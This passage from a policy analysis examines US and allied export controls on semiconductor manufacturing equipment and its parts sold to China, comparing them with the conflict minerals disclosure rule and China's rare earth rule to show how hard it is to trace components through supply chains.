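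Before the rule, a compliance officer could check a customer's name against a public list. Under the rule, the officer also had to find out who owned the customer, who owned those owners, and whether any of them were listed. A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exemption. A large minority stake or shared directors did not trigger the rule, but they were red flags that called for further checks. Liability was strict, so BIS could hold a seller liable even for an honest mistake.

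Applied Materials expected the rule to reduce its revenue by $600 million, or about 2% of its annual sales, in its 2026 financial year, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026* (2025). The company said the rule would make it harder to export some products and to supply certain parts and services to some Chinese customers without a licence.

The affiliates rule would have covered many subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC, but it extends only to companies that a listed company owns, not to its owner or sister companies. Several Huawei-linked companies are sisters. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen owns SwaySure, PST, SiCarrier and another fab, PXW. BIS listed PXW in 2022 but did not list SwaySure and PST until two years later. Even if the rule had been in force in 2022, PXW's listing would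 not have covered the other two, because PXW did not own them. BIS would have had to list the city's investment company or each of the fabs.

A lower ownership threshold would catch some companies that had cut a listed owner's stake to 49%, but it would not solve that problem. The committee notes that Chinese firms can help each other evade controls without any formal ownership link.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and stayed in force for six weeks. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes an exchange in which China paused its new limits on rare earth exports, among other measures.

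The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) scheduled the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026 and estimated that the pause would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That number is small next to Applied Materials' forecast, perhaps because one application can cover a lot of equipment and companies do not always apply when they expect a refusal.

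The restrictions did not return on schedule. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce in September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its own suspensions under the truce. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports the extension for rare earths, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports the one for 16 American organisations.

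BIS introduced the affiliates rule to close a security gap, and that gap is open again for reasons unrelated to whether the rule worked. Chinese experts quoted in Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, want Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. American supporters of the rule worry instead that Beijing has learned it can get a restriction lifted by threatening to cut off rare earths. Meanwhile, toolmakers have little reason to spend money tracing ownership under a rule that may never return.

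### Controlling every tool that handles 300 mm wafers

McGuire and the committee propose that BIS refuse licences to send China any chipmaking tool that can process 300 mm wafers, whoever the buyer is. The committee would make exceptions only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantities.

The largest wafers in commercial use are 300 mm in diameter. Each has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so a fab gets more than twice as many chips from each pass through a machine. All advanced chips are made on 300 mm wafers, as are most others at 90 nm or below. Many simpler sensors, power chips and analogue chips are still made on 200 mm wafers, and tools that can handle only that size would stay on sale.

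Wafer size is a good legal test because a customs officer can look it up and toolmakers would find it hard to evade. Nvidia got under a limit by reducing its chips' connection speeds, but a toolmaker that reduced wafer size would make its tool useless for advanced chips. Manufacturers sell some machines that a fab can convert from 200 to 300 mm, however, so BIS would have to decide whether "can process" includes machines that need a conversion kit. If it does, some fabs that use only 200 mm wafers will also lose access to tools.

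ASML's sales show how much it can matter whether a control covers named buyers or a whole country. Chinese orders for the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i immersion machines fell to zero after the Dutch government blocked their sale to the entire country, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which needed a licence only for certain fabs, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP takes this as evidence that Chinese buyers adapted to the narrower control. Some were probably also stockpiling because they feared a broader one.

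BIS restricts sales to certain Chinese fabs of listed node-agnostic tools that China would struggle to replace, including ion implanters and etching, deposition and inspection machines. McGuire's narrower proposal is to extend those limits to the whole country. The committee wants both this measure and a 300 mm control, because the 300 mm control would cover many but not all of the listed tools.

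### Ordinary chips and foreign-owned fabs

The same 300 mm tools make chips for cars, washing machines and phone cameras, so the 300 mm proposal goes much further than the rules on Nvidia or HBM, which don't affect most of the Chinese chip industry.

In the committee's figures for four of the five toolmakers, companies that were on a US list by February 2025 provided 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. If that share held for all five in 2024, about $17 billion of the $38 billion came from those companies and $21 billion from other customers. Most modern tools are for 300 mm wafers, so a country-wide control would probably stop most of the $21 billion. It would also stop sales for ordinary production at listed companies, including SMIC, which makes mostly older chips.

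McGuire treats this as an aim of the proposal. China made 34% of the world's mature chips (28 nm or older nodes) in 2023 and is forecast to make 47% by 2027. McGuire fears that Beijing could use this position as leverage over other countries, and says the only way to slow the growth is to withhold the tools. The committee adds that weapons depend on older chips. These arguments about industrial power and military supply may be good, but a reader concerned only with AI has to judge the proposal by what it adds to limits on AI chips, and for that purpose it blocks a great deal of unrelated trade.

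A ban on tool sales would first affect new fabs and expansions, because existing fabs could keep using the machines they have. The committee's claim that China's advanced production "would grind to a halt" depends on also cutting off parts, consumables and repairs, which it recommends. Those measures would also hit existing production of ordinary chips.

Restricting fewer kinds of tools would not necessarily protect ordinary fabs. A fab needs a complete set of machines, so if it cannot find substitutes for the ion implanters on BIS's list, it cannot open a new 28 nm line even if every other tool is available. McGuire's narrower option would therefore be easier on some toolmakers than on Chinese makers of car chips. To spare ordinary production, BIS would have to make exceptions for particular buyers, which would again require knowing who they were.

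That is easiest for foreign-owned fabs. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing, all on 300 mm wafers. Neither the committee nor McGuire makes an exception for them. Without one, the proposal would stop companies from allied countries and Taiwan from modernising fabs they have invested billions of dollars in, and would reduce the supply of memory to the rest of the world.

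The validated end-user programme used to let these fabs import American tools without a licence for each shipment. BIS ended that arrangement at the end of 2025 and reportedly gave all three companies annual licences for 2026 instead. It could do the same under a 300 mm control, much as Khan's 2021 brief suggested. There are only a few such fabs, and their owners are well known and have good reason to keep their technology from Chinese competitors.

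The exceptions would amount to a list of permitted buyers, which is much harder to evade than a list of forbidden ones. A company can get around a blacklist by opening a shell firm and buying through it until officials notice, but a control that blocks everyone except a few approved fabs would block the shell firm too. BIS already does something similar in its foundry rule, which has a list of approved designers.

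Extending the permitted list to Chinese-owned fabs that make only ordinary chips would remove most of the remaining objection, but it would also bring back the problem the 300 mm test was supposed to solve. Hua Hong could have qualified for such a list in 2024 as a maker of older chips, and by early 2026 it was preparing to make 7 nm chips at a fab it advertised for 28 and 22 nm production.

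## Parts for chipmaking tools: sales to Chinese equipment makers

A Chinese fab that cannot import a machine can try to buy one from a Chinese toolmaker. In late 2025, McGuire thought that a fab using only Chinese machines could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a generation that dates from 2004. Chinese toolmakers are trying to build better machines using imported parts. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of the main subsystems, and some American politicians and researchers want export controls to cover these too.

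### What is inside a lithography machine

The parts in an immersion DUV machine vary widely. The light source is a laser that fires ultraviolet pulses from a chamber of high-pressure gas. Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, and Gigaphoton in Japan make these lasers. McGuire says the timing of the pulses can vary by no more than a few trillionths of a second.

The light passes through the photomask and then through a column of lenses, which shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size. Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML. Nikon, ASML's rival in immersion machines, makes its own.

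The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages, which are motor-driven platforms. The machine exposes the wafer through a narrow slit, so both stages must move while the light is on. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer. Overlay accuracy, the measure that the Dutch and American limits use, depends heavily on how precisely the stages move. Pumps and valves keep water flowing under the lens and remove it before it leaves drops behind. The machine also needs sensors, power supplies, cooling equipment, cables and many screws.

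An EUV machine is even more complicated, with more than 100,000 parts. The 5,100 suppliers in ASML's annual report include firms that sell the company services or office goods, but not the suppliers' own suppliers.

To decide which parts to control, a government needs to know how many firms make each part and how many industries use it:

| Part | Who makes it | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines | Zeiss | Nobody |
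| Lasers for immersion lithography | Cymer and Gigaphoton | Few buyers outside lithography |
| Electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by electrical attraction | A few firms, mostly Japanese and American | Makers of etching, deposition and other chipmaking tools |
| Radio-frequency generators, which power the electrically charged gas in etching machines | Several firms in the United States, Japan and Europe | Makers of solar panels, displays and coated glass |
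| Vacuum pumps and valves | Many firms | Drug makers, food processors and laboratories |
| Screws, cables and seals | Thousands of firms | Almost every industry |

The parts at the top of the table are the easiest to control. Even ASML has only one source for its optics, Zeiss. According to a post on longform.social about ASML's annual report, the company considers it uneconomic to have several suppliers for EUV components because they are so specialised. The post also reports that ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion for new capacity by the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier. If Germany stopped Zeiss from selling to a Chinese toolmaker, the toolmaker would struggle to find another source. Controlling the parts at the bottom would affect a huge number of sellers and customers who have nothing to do with chips.

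### The "specially designed" test

The US Commerce Control List already restricts many advanced chipmaking tools and the components "specially designed" for them. US regulations define "specially designed" with a two-step test.

The first step catches almost everything. A part qualifies if it is for use in or with a controlled machine, or if its development gave it the properties that let it reach a controlled level of performance. The second step then releases many of these parts. A part is free if, for example, any one of these is true:

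- It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar simple item.
- It is equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to a part in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production.
- Its developer intended it from the start for both controlled and uncontrolled products.
- Its developer intended it as a general-purpose part, with no particular product in mind.
- The government has formally decided that it is not specially designed.

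"Uncontrolled" here includes products under only the lightest export controls. A company that relies on what its developers intended needs documents from the time of the design work to prove it.

Suppose an American company designs a vacuum pump for freeze-drying drugs, coating spectacle lenses and any other job that needs a vacuum. A toolmaker then buys the pump for an advanced deposition machine. The first step of the test catches the pump because it is now for use in a controlled machine, but the second step releases it because it was designed for general use.

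The toolmaker later asks for a version with a special coating and a mounting made only for this machine. None of the releases applies, so the new pump needs a licence for China. But if the toolmaker then uses the same pump in an older, uncontrolled machine, the pump becomes equivalent to a part in an uncontrolled product and no longer counts as specially designed. Toolmakers reuse modules across machines to save money, which can gradually release parts from control without anyone trying to evade the rules.

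The releases protect ordinary trade. Without them, a company might need a licence to send China a standard pump just because one customer had put it in a controlled machine. But the releases may also cover parts that are hard to make. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, testified that highly specialised components are often uncontrolled, and that American and allied companies may sell China some parts of even EUV machines, though Ball did not say which.

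The test also does not cover parts for tools that are not under country-wide control. Chinese toolmakers build many such tools and can use the experience to build more advanced ones. To cut off these parts, BIS had to restrict the toolmakers themselves.

### The listing of Chinese toolmakers

BIS put SMEE, then China's best-known lithography company, on the Entity List in December 2022. Two years later it added 140 companies, many of them toolmakers or their suppliers. TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024) names NAURA (etching, deposition and cleaning machines), Piotech (deposition machines) and ACM Research (cleaning machines). McGuire says the list now includes the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers.

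Selling any American part to a company on the Entity List generally requires a US licence, even if the part is general-purpose. An ordinary American pump that is not "specially designed" can therefore go to a Chinese drug factory without a licence, but not to NAURA, which is on the list. The Netherlands and Japan have no equivalent limits. According to McGuire, allied governments restrict only parts specially designed for tools under country-wide control, and their companies may sell other parts freely to Chinese toolmakers.

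For a pump, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Type of pump | Sale to an unlisted Chinese toolmaker | Sale to NAURA |
|---|---|---|
| American, general-purpose | Usually no licence | US licence |
| American, specially designed for a controlled tool | US licence | US licence |
| Japanese, general-purpose | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Japanese, specially designed for a controlled tool | Japanese licence | Japanese licence |

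The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 does not close the gap in controls on parts sold to Chinese equipment makers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the first 16 companies covered by the version of the rule for named fabs as fabs and research centres. Japanese goods are also exempt.

McGuire proposes applying this rule to every Chinese toolmaker and suspending the exemption until allies adopt equivalent controls. That would stop allied companies from replacing American suppliers. BIS would probably also have to expand the list of goods the rule covers, because it applies only to specified kinds of chipmaking equipment, which don't include ordinary Japanese pumps.

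Unlisted subsidiaries of listed toolmakers are another gap, because they can still buy many American parts while the affiliates rule remains suspended. McGuire wants BIS to list every Chinese toolmaker and all its affiliates.

### What the listings did to Chinese toolmakers

The public evidence on how many parts the listed companies lost is indirect. McGuire thinks suppliers in allied countries "significantly" weakened the effect of the listings, which is plausible. If NAURA designed a machine to take either an American or a Japanese generator, losing the American one would delay the machine somewhat and perhaps reduce its performance, but NAURA could still deliver it.

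Chinese toolmakers have not collapsed. NAURA's revenue in the first half of 2025, soon after its listing, was nearly 30% higher than a year earlier. Liu (2026) reports in *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs* that Piotech was looking to take over another toolmaker, Wuxi Shangji. A company that could not get parts for its own machines would be less likely to attempt a takeover.

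Competition from China has also begun to hurt foreign toolmakers. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reports that five large Japanese companies' combined sales to China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* describes an overcrowded market in November 2026, with dozens of Chinese firms making or developing similar equipment for every step of production. Insiders told Yicai that the US-led restrictions had hastened this growth.

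This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of losing American parts. Washington was also restricting sales of foreign machines to Chinese fabs, which gave the fabs a reason to buy Chinese ones. NAURA could have suffered from the loss of parts and still sold more because its customers had fewer alternatives. Listed companies may also have stockpiled parts, in which case the shortages would come later. And sales figures are weak evidence of whether a machine performs as well as the one it replaced.

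Chinese companies' forecasts are also unreliable. In *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, Noon (2024) repeated a prediction by the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker that domestic machines could replace 80% of imported ones by the end of 2024, but Chinese fabs were still buying foreign machines on a large scale that year.

At most, the evidence shows that cutting off American parts alone did not stop the industry's growth. It provides little information about how a control that Japan and Europe also joined would work, because no one has tried one.

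### The November 2025 hearing and the February 2026 letter

On 20 November 2025, a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. The witnesses were McGuire, Dean Ball of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official.

Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which in July 2025 called for new controls on subsystems of chipmaking tools. He told the subcommittee that the government should first try to persuade allies to close the gaps, and use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy did not succeed soon. He also warned that unilateral U.S. controls can harm American companies and help their foreign competitors.

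Wolf was more cautious. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an automated summary of the hearing, reports that he wanted policymakers to define loopholes precisely and avoid undue harm to American industry. The Star's *'Close the loopholes'* (2025) reports that he considered cooperation with allies essential and said that only two US officers abroad dealt specifically with export controls on China. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that he urged Congress to help BIS hire more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. Controls on parts would increase the need for such staff, since officials would have to judge thousands of components instead of a few dozen kinds of machine.

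Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that advanced tools and their parts were strong candidates for control. In her opening remarks, she argued that the main obstacle was President Trump's use of export controls as leverage in trade talks (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2025). Because of that link, she said, Beijing could treat any new control as a restart of the tariff war. Even a well-designed parts control would face this problem.

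Eight members of Congress from both parties took up the idea in a letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 9 February 2026 (full text in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). They asked the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". Their example was the electrostatic chuck, which many etching and deposition machines use to hold wafers because suction does not work in a vacuum chamber.

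The letter proposed deadlines for allies to act. It said that if they missed them, the United States should be ready to close the gaps itself, including by banning American components from key foreign tools bound for China. Such a ban would stop ASML from putting an American laser in a machine for a Chinese fab, whereas the Entity List is used to keep the laser from a Chinese toolmaker.

The threat is weaker than it looks for immersion machines, because ASML could try to replace Cymer's lasers with ones from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier, although it would also have to replace any other American components. Unless Japan joined in, Gigaphoton could gain business with little effect on the Chinese fab.

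Controlling only the parts that China cannot make would leave out most ordinary parts. Officials could also drop a part from the list once Chinese firms produced it, so that foreign suppliers could compete with them. But they would need to find out what thousands of Chinese firms can do, and "cannot produce" has no clear meaning. A Chinese company may make a chuck that works for 28 nm chips but wears out quickly or spoils too many 7 nm ones. If officials counted that as Chinese production, they would lift the control while it still mattered, but insisting on equal quality might keep controls on thousands of parts for many years.

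### Parts first or machines first?

As Chinese chipmaking machines improve, Chinese fabs will need fewer foreign ones, so limits on selling foreign machines will matter less. The case for controlling parts is that if the Chinese machines depend on foreign parts, other governments will still have some influence over how many China can build. They may need to withhold only a few kinds of parts. A toolmaker that can get eleven of a machine's twelve subsystems in China cannot deliver the machine until it finds the twelfth, even if that one accounts for only a small share of the price.

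The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) would control whole lithography machines first and leave components to later legislation, noting that assembling a machine from parts is much harder than buying one. It does want controls on vital components, to stop Chinese buyers from getting restricted components through other countries and assembling machines at home.

AEI is probably right about the priority for lithography. Reuters' *US lawmakers push to curb China's access to chipmaking tools* says that Chinese scientists have built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, but that China still has great difficulty copying Western precision optics. The team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines. Second-hand parts can evidently help engineers build a prototype, but building a machine that prints thousands of good wafers a day is much harder. A Chinese fab that can still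 buy an immersion machine from ASML gets a working production tool.

Parts can also improve machines that China already has. The February letter cites Financial Times reporting that Chinese companies are upgrading imported lithography tools, probably beyond the export limits. A fab that fits a better stage or sensor to an older machine may gain some of the accuracy that governments tried to withhold. A control on whole machines would not stop such upgrades.

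AEI's argument is also less persuasive for etching and deposition. NAURA and Piotech already assemble such machines and sell them to fabs, so losing a key subsystem could interrupt their production immediately. If governments banned foreign machines but left parts for a later law, Chinese toolmakers would have the home market largely to themselves and could still buy parts abroad. They could also use the delay to stockpile parts, as Chinese companies did with HBM and lithography machines before earlier limits. A broader ban on machines therefore strengthens the case for controlling the most important parts at the same time. Members of the US Congress seem to agree, since the official title of the *MATCH Act* covers both tools and their components.

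McGuire also suggests restricting Chinese toolmakers' customers. The United States would ban sales of Chinese chipmaking tools in the United States and forbid any fab in the world that uses American tools from using Chinese ones. Officials would have to monitor a limited number of fabs instead of thousands of parts suppliers. But Chinese toolmakers sell mostly to Chinese fabs, many of which can no longer buy American tools freely and so would have less reason to comply. The measure would therefore hinder Chinese toolmakers' expansion abroad more than their growth in China.

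Controls on parts also have costs for American companies. By April 2026, industry groups and the White House had raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, from the newsletter Semiliterate, argues that broad controls imposed without allies would hurt American toolmakers more than their Chinese targets. It favours limits on selected equipment for selected firms, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan.

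American parts makers already face a disadvantage much like the one critics fear, because they cannot sell freely to NAURA and their Japanese competitors can. If Japan adopted matching limits, that disadvantage would disappear, but Japanese suppliers would lose sales too, and Tokyo would have to consider whether China might retaliate.

How much controls would disrupt ordinary trade depends on the part. Stopping sales of Zeiss optics or lithography lasers to Chinese toolmakers would barely affect other industries. Electrostatic chucks are harder to control without affecting other trade, since the same supplier may sell them for machines that make car chips. A country-wide ban on pumps and valves would hit drug factories and food processors, so it makes more sense to apply restrictions only to named toolmakers.

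That approach is easy to evade, because a distributor can buy a pump ostensibly for a chemical plant and then sell it to a toolmaker. ASML can monitor its machines online, but few pump makers know where their products end up. American officials cannot easily check either. According to the February letter, inspections in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are conducted under escort. By the time inspectors arrive, a diverted pump could be inside a finished etching machine at another company's fab.

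## Tracing inputs through thousands of suppliers: conflict minerals and rare earths

To control ordinary pumps and valves, a government would need to know where each one went after every sale. No government has tried to trace all the parts of a chipmaking tool, but two have written rules for tracing metals through supply chains that are just as long. American companies have had to report on the origin of four minerals since 2014. In October 2025 China announced a rule for foreign goods that contain small amounts of its rare earths.

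### What the conflict minerals rule requires

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) profit from mining, for example by taxing miners for access. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about financial regulation, aimed to reduce that income. It covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, all of which the electronics industry uses.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wrote the detailed rule. It bans nothing and only requires disclosure. According to a fact sheet from the SEC (2012), a company has to go through these steps:

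1. It decides whether any of the four minerals is necessary to the function or production of something it makes or hires others to make. Putting its brand on another firm's generic product does not count.
2. It makes a reasonable inquiry, in good faith, into the minerals' country of origin.
3. If it has no reason to believe that they came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, or if they came from scrap, it reports this and stops.
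4. Otherwise it carries out "due diligence" on the source of the minerals and their chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held them.
5. It publishes a report on what it found, including the plants that processed the minerals and its efforts to locate the mine.
6. It hires an independent auditor to check the report.

Companies that could not find the answer were allowed to call their products "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit for the first two years, or the first four for smaller companies.

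The SEC first estimated the cost at $71.2 million, while the National Association of Manufacturers expected $9–16 billion. A Tulane University study found that the SEC had left out many of the firms that would have to do the work, and that the manufacturers had inflated the number of suppliers by ignoring how much they overlap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported the SEC's final estimate as $3–4 billion at first and $207–609 million a year after that. Schwartz and Nelson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, called the initial figure "baseless". Anyone estimating the cost of a broad control on tool parts would have the same difficulty, because the cost depends mainly on how many firms are involved and nobody has counted them.

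### What companies found out

GAO examined a sample of company filings every year. The figures below come from GAO (2016) and *Conflict Minerals* (2024), GAO's last report on the subject.

| | Filings in 2015 | Filings in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that filed | 1,283 | 1,017 |
| Reached a preliminary finding on origin | 49% | 63% |
| Went on to due diligence | 79% | 94% |
| Of those, could not establish the origin | 67% | 62% |
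| Of those, could tell whether armed groups had benefited | About 3% | 15% |

The filings show no clear improvement over the eight years from 2015 to 2023. The drop from 67% to 62% may not reflect a real change, because the estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings put the share at 53%. The proportion of filers attempting due diligence also rose, from 79% to 94%. As a share of all filers, those that tried and failed to establish the origin were therefore about 53% in 2015 (79% × 67%) and 58% in 2023 (94% × 62%).

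Companies got better at the preliminary inquiry, but mostly at determining that their minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbours. The share reporting this rose from 29% to 47%. None of the sampled companies that did due diligence in 2023 could rule the region out.

These results may make tracing look harder than it is. A manufacturer that knows the source of nearly all its tin may still have to report that it could not determine the origin of its minerals. Companies have also had little reason to try harder. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) explains that the rule is still in force, but since April 2017 SEC staff have not recommended enforcement action against companies that skip the due diligence and the report. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an independent audit. Nobody knows how much companies could trace if failing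 to determine a mineral's origin led to a fine or a blocked shipment.

GAO found no evidence that the rule had achieved its larger purpose of reducing violence in the eastern DRC, and found that it was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines. One possible reason is that armed groups turned to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. However, experts and industry representatives told GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to keep better records.

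### China's 0.1% rule

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, and chipmaking tools use strong magnets in their motors. Some deposition tools also use rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of material from which the tool knocks atoms onto a wafer. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

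On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that it would control some of these metals even inside foreign products. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a Chinese permit to export a listed product to another foreign country if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The notice treats Taiwan as foreign for this purpose, so the rule would have covered a Dutch company's deliveries to TSMC but not to SMIC.

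The list covered only certain products containing rare earths: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules containing such magnets, and several kinds of sputtering target. But according to Squire Patton Boggs, the notice also covered listed items made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, and no minimum share applied to those items.

Officials would generally refuse permits for foreign military users, and for companies on China's control lists and their subsidiaries. They would review applications case by case if the goods were for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment and materials to make either, or AI research with potential military uses.

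Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes China's rare earth export controls as a Chinese version of the US de minimis and foreign direct product rules, together with a 50% ownership rule like the one BIS had introduced ten days earlier.

### How a toolmaker would have had to comply

Suppose a Dutch toolmaker is building a $60 million immersion machine for TSMC, and a Japanese supplier makes the motors that move the wafer. The prices and quantities here are assumptions.

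1. A Chinese exporter sells dysprosium to a Japanese magnet maker with a "declaration of compliance", a form stating that the metal is subject to Chinese controls.
2. The magnet maker sells magnets to the motor maker and fills in a new declaration, giving the share of Chinese rare earths in the magnets' value.
3. The motor maker does its own calculation. Each motor costs $20,000 and contains $40 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.2%. It therefore needs a permit to send the motor to the Netherlands.
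4. It applies to MOFCOM, with documents in Chinese. The motor is for equipment that can make chips at 14 nm or below, so officials review the application case by case.
5. The toolmaker adds up the listed rare earths in every motor, pump and sensor in its machine. The limit for the whole machine is 0.1% of $60 million, or $60,000. If dysprosium costs $500 a kilogram and makes up 4% of each magnet, the machine would need three tonnes of these magnets to reach it.
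6. The finished machine probably falls below the limit. But if TSMC later needs a spare motor, the motor is over the limit again, and the toolmaker needs a permit to send it.

A limit based on value therefore covers cheap parts more easily than the expensive machines they go into. Small suppliers and the repair business would have had to do much of the paperwork. A machine also can't leave the factory while one of its motors is held in Japan until a permit is issued.

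The toolmaker could not have skipped step 5. The list of controlled goods contains only parts, components and modules, but the model declaration also applies the 0.1% test to products that customers can use on their own. Exporters in doubt could email MOFCOM, but MOFCOM could not tell them what was in a supplier's magnet. The form also did not require a supplier to name its own suppliers, which protected trade secrets but left the toolmaker with a percentage it could not check.

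### The suspension

Companies had less than two months to prepare. The law firm Jones Day advised multinationals to review their sourcing, manufacturing and distribution promptly. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, noted that the terms resembled American rules but covered a wide range of commercial goods, whether or not they mattered for national security. President Trump responded to China's rules by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

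China suspended the rule for a year under the truce that also paused the American affiliates rule. The suspension came before the 0.1% test was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so the test never applied, and there is no evidence of whether toolmakers could have complied. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a separate waiver, for exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States, runs until 27 January.

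An older, simpler control has stayed in force. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence to send seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, abroad. A table of China's measures by the law firm Pillsbury shows that the truce did not suspend this requirement. Chinese customs can enforce it at the border without anyone in Japan or the Netherlands having to calculate anything. China can use it to cut off a foreign magnet maker's supply of dysprosium, but not to decide which toolmaker or fab gets the magnets. The October rule would have added that power.

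### Why each tier makes tracing harder

The conflict minerals rule and the Chinese rule both depend on firms passing accurate statements to their customers. A buyer usually knows its direct suppliers, who know their own suppliers, and so on up to the mine or refinery.

If every firm has ten suppliers and no two firms share one, a buyer has 10 suppliers in the first tier, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth. Each fourth-tier supplier is at the end of a separate route, which the buyer can trace only if all four firms along it answer accurately. If each firm has a 90% chance of answering accurately, independently of the others, the buyer's chance of tracing a given route is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

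| Depth of tracing | Routes | Traced correctly if 90% of answers are accurate | Traced correctly if 99% are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tier | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 tiers | 100 | 81 | 98 |
| 3 tiers | 1,000 | 729 | 970 |
| 4 tiers | 10,000 | 6,561 | 9,606 |

Even with 99% accuracy, the buyer would have wrong or missing information about almost 400 routes at the fourth tier. A company that has to vouch for its whole product needs correct information about every route. With 90% accuracy, the chance that all ten direct suppliers answer correctly is 35%, and the chance that all 110 firms in the first two tiers do is about one in 100,000.

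Real supply chains are less extreme because suppliers overlap, as the Tulane study pointed out. An industry representative told GAO that a company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Overlap reduces the number of firms a company has to ask, but it does not shorten the routes, and one wrong answer from a widely shared supplier introduces errors into the tracing of many routes.

The assumption of 90% accuracy may be too high. In 2023, 42% of the companies that surveyed their suppliers reported that some had not replied, and 43% of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they had not made the goods. Other suppliers sent information about everything they sold, whether or not the customer had bought it. Some electronic components pass back and forth between two or three plants, so even an honest supplier may struggle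 to trace their path.

Secrecy also makes tracing harder. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, because a competitor who knew them could approach the same mines. Some audit programmes therefore give customers only a combined list of the countries their smelters buy from. A firm that makes valves for an etching machine has a similar reason to hide its suppliers, since the toolmaker could otherwise buy from them directly.

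Interchangeable goods are hard to trace even when everyone cooperates. Once a smelter has melted ore from two mines together, nobody can tell which mine a bar of tin came from. Parts stay separate, but a factory with two approved suppliers for the same seal may use whichever seal is in stock, and few firms record which supplier's seal went into which pump.

Export controls create a difficulty that neither of these rules did. A manufacturer asking its suppliers about tin is their customer, so they have some reason to cooperate. A pump maker trying to stop diversion has to question its buyers and their buyers, who can take their business elsewhere. Most wrong answers about tin probably come from carelessness or ignorance, but a company buying pumps for a blacklisted toolmaker will lie, and its paperwork may well look better than average.

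### Serial numbers and chain-of-custody records

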